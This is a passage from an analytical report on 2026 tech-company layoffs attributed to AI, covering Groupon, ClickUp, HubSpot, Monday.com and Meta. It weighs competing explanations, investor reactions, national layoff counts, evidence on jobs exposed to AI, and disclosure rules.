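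Monday.com gave the fullest explanation. Its co-chief executive, Eran Zinman, wrote that in nine months the company had gone from helping customers manage their work to doing the work for them, with people and AI agents side by side. He wanted fewer layers of management, more independent teams and more staff working on site with customers. The company expected to keep hiring in some areas, and he promised to reinvest "the vast majority of the savings" in staff, products, AI and growth. That promise is easier to keep than Evans's at ClickUp because spending on computing would also count.

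Zinman's denial and his explanation are compatible, since a company can dismiss 620 people in order to hire as many others for different kinds of jobs. In that case Monday.com's headcount should recover over the next year or two. If software has taken over the work, headcount should stay down. Monday.com's plan to write off $30 million to $35 million on office space, about as much as it expected to spend on severance, suggests that it doesn't expect a full recovery. But companies also give up offices because their staff work from home.

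Etsy is a closer match for Groupon. Both run marketplaces, and Etsy had roughly 1,800 employees before the cut. Excluding Depop, a clothing resale site it had sold to eBay, Etsy's revenue grew by more than 6% in the second quarter, while Groupon's fell by 1%. Etsy still made a loss, after a profit of nearly $29 million a year earlier. A company that has just reported a loss has an obvious motive to save money, though Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, may be right that cost was not the reason for the cut.

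HubSpot was in better shape and could clearly have afforded to keep the people it laid off. Its revenue rose 20% in the second quarter, to nearly $912 million, and it kept its revenue forecast unchanged when it announced the cut. Two months earlier, it had authorized up to $1.0 billion in share buybacks, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The layoff would cost $65 million to $75 million, mostly in severance, and Puri (2026), in *HubSpot Axes 660 Jobs as AI Reshapes Company*, reports that some employees could get up to 30 weeks' base pay.

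Groupon's expected cost of $17,500 to $32,500 per position was well below HubSpot's expected charges of about $98,000 to $114,000 per job and Monday.com's expected severance of about $48,000 to $56,000. Some of this gap reflects more generous terms at HubSpot and Monday.com, but it fits the earlier sign that Groupon was mostly cutting cheaper positions.

In February, by contrast, Jack Dorsey had cited AI as the reason for cutting 4,000 jobs at the payments company Block. He said that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". By summer, companies had more reason to avoid such statements, so their denials that AI replaced workers are no more reliable than claims that it did. Meta's employees had rebelled against the idea that AI would replace them, and Groupon had warned investors that it might be unable to substantiate its claims about AI.

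### Four meanings of an AI layoff

When a company connects a layoff with AI, it may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

It may mean that AI already does the work. Dorsey came close to claiming this, and Salesforce's cut of 4,000 customer support jobs in September 2025 is another possible case. To show this, a company would need to handle the same workload with fewer people, without passing the work to contractors or letting quality fall. Groupon's best evidence is its report in August that AI was resolving most customer support contacts, but it published the report after deciding on the cut and didn't say how many support jobs had gone.

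A company may instead expect AI to do the work later. Groupon was still piloting its voice agents when it planned to shrink its sales team. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Dismissing people before the technology is ready is riskier than waiting, because if it doesn't work well enough, the remaining staff have to do the work or the company has to hire again.

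Other companies cut jobs to spend the money on AI. The software company Atlassian, for example, planned to use the savings from 1,600 job cuts in March to pay for more AI, according to The Irish Times (2026). Companies can make such cuts even if AI doesn't take over the work, some of which may stop. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers. This explanation fits Groupon poorly, because the company planned to spend at most $6 million of its 2026 savings on AI, marketing and staff combined. ClickUp promised most of its savings to its employees, though it also had rising computing costs to cover.

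Finally, AI may change the market for what a company sells. Office software companies usually charge for each user. A customer with 100 users at $20 each pays $2,000 a month. If AI agents let that customer manage with 80 users, the software company loses $400 a month even though its product is as good as before. It then has a reason to sell the work of agents instead, and may need different engineers and salespeople. Monday.com and HubSpot both gave this kind of explanation. It fits ClickUp equally well, since ClickUp expects to eventually earn most of its revenue from agents. Groupon also expects AI to change how people shop, but its plans for customers' agents explain little about why it cut staff in customer service and human resources.

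Most of the apparent contradiction in the denials disappears when these claims are considered separately. HubSpot's chief executive, Yamini Rangan, denied that AI had made the 660 jobs unnecessary but said it had changed what HubSpot sells, and both can be true. Senkypl and Evans denied only that the purpose was to save money, which leaves open whether AI could do the work.

### Meta's abandoned second round

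Meta planned to go much further than Groupon or ClickUp, then stopped. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Meta executives met in January and planned a company in which AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. They considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. The plan, called Project OT, had two rounds of cuts, in May and November. One human resources executive expected the cuts to total at least the roughly 25% of staff that Meta had cut three years earlier.

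On the night of 19 May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called off planning for the November round of layoffs. Meta dismissed 10% of its employees the next day, a day before ClickUp announced its layoff and Groupon's board approved its plan.

Meta, Groupon and ClickUp had very similar ideas. Meta wanted to be "AI native", with small, "talent-dense" groups of staff overseeing AI agents. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* describes how the company replaced teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all called builders, and removed middle managers. Its executives had admired startups in Asia that worked this way. Groupon had "speedboats", builders and "talent density", and ClickUp had builders too. Each company may have worked out for itself what AI makes possible, but some of the similarity probably comes from copying, which a company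 can do without knowing whether the structure will work there.

According to Meta's internal figures, changes to the code of its internal platforms rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users rose only 36%. This fits Evans's warning that agents can produce code faster than a company can turn it into something useful. However, the two counts cover different kinds of change, so they don't show that most of the extra code was wasted. Meta's major technical and security incidents also rose 40%, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%.

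Those incidents may have causes other than AI. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that Meta also moved 20% to 30% of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training. Some teams shrank by 30% to 40% and struggled with their workload, partly because engineers who knew the systems had left. Groupon had warned its investors about the same loss of knowledge. A company that adopts agents while cutting experienced staff will find it hard to tell which change caused its problems.

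Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and that the most drastic scenarios would have cut some teams by up to 60%. It said it had never intended to cut the whole workforce by that much, that several major units were excluded, and that moving people to other jobs was always an option. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. The agents had fallen short of expectations, but the share of employees with a favourable view of the company had also dropped from 74% to 55%, and some investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI.

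Meta's case is good evidence that a large company with strong engineers could not rely on the agents of spring 2026 to support cuts of this size. It is weaker evidence about later agents. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not advanced as quickly as he had expected, and predicted that they would improve within three to six months.

Job cuts would also pay for little of Meta's AI spending. The company planned to spend at least $130 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If it dismissed 10,000 people who each cost $300,000 a year, it would save $3 billion a year, or about 2% of that amount. A layoff of this size may still reassure investors that the company is watching its costs.

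### Explanations that need little or no AI

Critics of AI layoffs offer several other causes. Two of them, earlier over-hiring and weak demand, would give a company reason to cut jobs even if AI agents did not exist.

Gaurav Agarwal, ClickUp's president, described over-hiring when he said that software companies had become used to adding people because their margins were high. If over-hiring is the main cause of a company's layoffs, its staff should have grown faster than its business, and it should be able to cut jobs without AI and lose little output. Groupon fits this explanation poorly because it had already lost more than half its employees since 2021. ClickUp's workforce grew by about 60% between its 2023 layoff and May 2026, but its revenue roughly doubled between 2022 and September 2025. ClickUp may still have hired for growth that didn't come, since Agarwal spoke of "re-acceleration",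 which suggests that growth had slowed.

If weak demand caused the layoffs, the companies' customers should have been buying less. This fits Groupon well, as its customers were buying fewer vouchers both before and after the announcement. It doesn't fit HubSpot, whose revenue was growing by 20%, and ClickUp hasn't published enough information to test it.

Weak demand and AI can also cause layoffs together. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A manager who knows that software could replace some jobs may put off the unpopular cuts until sales fall. This is a plausible account of Groupon's layoffs, so proof of weak demand would not rule out AI as a cause.

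A third explanation is pressure from investors. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, believes that many companies announced cuts to "impress" investors. He had seen no compelling evidence that they were automating much work. If he is right, the companies that cut jobs should be those whose shares have fallen, and they should announce better profits or buybacks around the same time. HubSpot's shares had lost about 45% in 2026 when it announced its layoff. Monday.com's had lost more than half their value that year, according to *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce* (Constantin, 2026). Groupon raised its profit forecast on the day it disclosed its layoff plan, and ClickUp was hoping to go public.

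This explanation fits all four companies, but AI still plays a part in it. Many software shares fell in 2026 because investors feared that AI would take the companies' customers. A chief executive who cuts jobs to win those investors back is responding to AI, even if the company's own AI agents do no useful work.

### AI washing

AI washing of layoffs means naming AI as the reason for job cuts that have other main causes, such as over-hiring, weak demand or pressure from investors. Frey suspects companies of doing this, and so does Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, who said she did not believe the big layoff announcements were "really that credible". Simon does think AI has an effect, but mainly by letting companies get by with less hiring.

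A company that is AI washing will probably be vague about which tasks its software has taken over, and will not compare its output before and after the cut. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives a practical standard from Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast: a company's plan must name the work AI changes.

Groupon partly meets this standard. It named the departments it would cut and described AI tools for all of them except human resources. ClickUp described the kinds of employee it wanted but not the work the 286 people had done. ClickUp also sells agents, so AI washing is a greater concern there than at Groupon.

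Vagueness doesn't prove that a company is misleading anyone. A manager may sincerely believe that a smaller team with AI will do better, but have no figures to support that belief. The developers in METR's 2025 experiment were also sincere when they overestimated how much AI had helped them.

### How investors responded

If companies cite AI to please investors, it has not usually worked. A Financial Times article, republished by The Irish Times in August, examined companies that had announced job cuts in the previous year and cited AI as a factor. Over the 30 trading days (about six weeks) after an announcement, their shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. Share prices rose the next day after fewer than half of the announcements.

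The article gives no sample size, so a few very bad results could account for much of the average. The Nasdaq is also a harsh benchmark because it includes the large chip and technology companies that gain most from spending on AI, while many of the companies cutting jobs make software that investors expect AI to harm. Their shares might have trailed the index even without layoffs. A comparison with similar software companies that did not cut jobs would be more informative.

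An earlier count by the broadcaster CNBC points the same way. *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (briefs.co, 2026) reports that 13 of 23 large companies that had linked layoffs to AI were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May. Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, a figure that excludes the ten companies that had not fallen. The split of 13 out of 23 is also close to what coin tosses would give.

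Groupon was an exception at first. Its shares rose by almost half in the two months after May, then lost the whole gain. None of these findings shows why a company cut jobs. Managers may have hoped for a jump like the one in Block's shares after its February announcement, though most companies that tried the same thing did not get one.

### Returns from the cuts, and rehiring

The consultancy Gartner has repeatedly warned that cutting staff does not ensure a return on AI. In the survey that Jungco cited in reporting on ClickUp, about 80% of companies using autonomous technology had cut jobs, but the cuts had not reliably improved their finances. In *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, Woollacott (2026) reported in December that Gartner said many companies were paying for their AI projects by reducing staff.

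This will probably cause trouble, because somebody has to explain the work to an agent and notice and correct its mistakes, and the people who know the work best are often those who have been doing it. ClickUp's seminar agent, for example, relied on the employee who built it to correct its mistakes.

The survey can't show that the cuts caused the poor returns. If 80 of every 100 companies cut jobs, only 20 are left for comparison, and they may differ in other ways. Struggling companies are more likely both to cut staff and to report disappointing results. The cuts may also have saved money that was then spent on other costs, such as computing.

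Gartner (2026) predicted in October that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they planned their workforces better. The forecast covers only employees whom AI replaced, so it can't be applied to all 400 positions at Groupon or all 286 at ClickUp.

Even an actual count of rehiring would need to be compared with rehiring after ordinary layoffs. Groupon, for example, cut sales staff and then hired again in 2025, before Project Foundry existed. The most telling sign would be a company advertising jobs it had said AI would do, in the same places as before.

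### National counts of AI layoffs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month. Challenger's similar count reached 214,218 by the end of November (CFi.CN, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). Through October it was about 193,000, so Goldman's total is roughly 8% higher. Faisal (2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*) points out that the bank has not shown how it counts.

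The next table shows how much Challenger's figures change from month to month. It combines the AI figures from Lichtenberg and CFi.CN with the totals in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | All announced job cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
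| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Challenger's monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI depends heavily on which large employers announce cuts that month and what reasons they give, so its 97% fall between May and October does not mean that AI became 97% less able to replace people. Groupon and ClickUp together account for less than 2% of the May figure, if Challenger counted them at all. The companies citing AI also changed. In November they included consumer goods makers and insurers, which tied AI and automation to long-term plans, as Andy Challenger explained in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so some of those jobs may not disappear for years.

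Counts of stated reasons can overstate AI's effect, because a company may name AI when it would have cut the jobs anyway. In 2026, cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% compared with the first eleven months of 2025, but all announced cuts fell by 41%. This could be because companies were giving a new reason for layoffs they would have made anyway, or because AI was replacing more people while other causes of layoffs faded. Government cuts, for example, fell by 92%.

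The counts can also understate AI's effect, because they leave out jobs that companies never advertise and workers who leave and aren't replaced. Goldman estimated in June, using its own model, that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of layoffs attributed to it. Denials add to the problem, because believing or rejecting a single one can change a monthly figure considerably. Rangan's denial concerned 660 HubSpot jobs, equal to about half of all the cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in October.

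US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). This is strong evidence against mass unemployment caused by AI, but it doesn't show whether AI caused particular layoffs. The US labour force has roughly 170 million people, so if all 208,000 people in Goldman's count were out of work at once, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

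### Whether the jobs cut were those most exposed to AI

If AI were causing the layoffs, they should be concentrated in jobs whose tasks AI can do. Goldman finds weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also finds that industries using more AI have had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, slower job growth. The relationship is statistically significant, but industries that adopt AI quickly may share other problems, such as the software companies' fallen share prices.

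The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, was more sceptical. Layoffs in the US information sector, which includes media and technology companies, had been rising since December 2025, but the lab could not link the rise directly to AI. It found little difference in wages, job growth or hiring between sectors exposed to AI and other occupations.

The evidence for an effect is strongest for young workers. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, cited by Faisal, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below the expected level. This is compatible with Yale's result if companies respond to AI mostly by hiring fewer beginners, since a change confined to people in their early twenties may not show up in an average for a whole occupation. It also agrees with Simon's view that AI's effect appears more in hiring than in large layoffs.

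Goldman's analysis is the most recent of these. Goldman economist Sarah Dong wrote that the impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months". In August the bank still described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October the bank saw them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Studies from early 2026 may therefore understate the effect. In January the research firm Oxford Economics called the evidence of job losses from AI "patchy" because productivity growth had not accelerated.

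Groupon and ClickUp made much larger cuts than most companies expected to make because of AI. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper published in February, executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% over three years. ClickUp cut 22% of its staff in a day. Software companies are more exposed to AI than the average employer, but a gap this large suggests that the general progress of AI wasn't the only cause.

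Two of the departments Groupon named, engineering and customer service, are clearly exposed to AI. This only weakly supports its explanation, because those departments and sales probably employed many of its people, and almost any large layoff would have reached them. A better test would compare the share of jobs lost in each department with how much of its work AI had taken over. Groupon could publish these figures without naming anyone. ClickUp would first have to say which departments lost people.

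### What employers have to report

US law does little to fill this gap. The federal WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. They must state when the jobs will end, but they don't have to state whether AI was a factor. A listed company must describe in its Form 8-K the circumstances that led to a restructuring, but it can do so in general terms, as Groupon and HubSpot did.

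In 2025 New York State went further and added a question to its layoff notices about whether automation contributed to the cuts and, if so, which technology. The question applies only to layoffs in New York that are large enough to require a notice, so it would not cover most of the jobs at a company based in Chicago or San Diego.

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. As introduced, it would require large companies to report regularly to the Department of Labor how many people they dismissed because of AI. They would also have to report hiring and retraining connected with AI, which layoff counts leave out.

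HubSpot's Irish employees may learn more about the reasons for its layoffs than its shareholders have, though that information may not become public. The company has its European headquarters in Dublin, and Irish law requires large employers to consult staff for at least 30 days before a collective redundancy. Employers must also give staff representatives the reasons for the cuts.

A reporting duty would still depend on how employers interpret "because of AI." HubSpot could truthfully answer no if the phrase means that AI does the work of the people it dismissed, and yes if it means that AI led the company to reorganize. Requiring employers to report which tasks had moved to software, and how many hours people used to spend on them, would leave much less room for interpretation, though those questions would be harder to answer.
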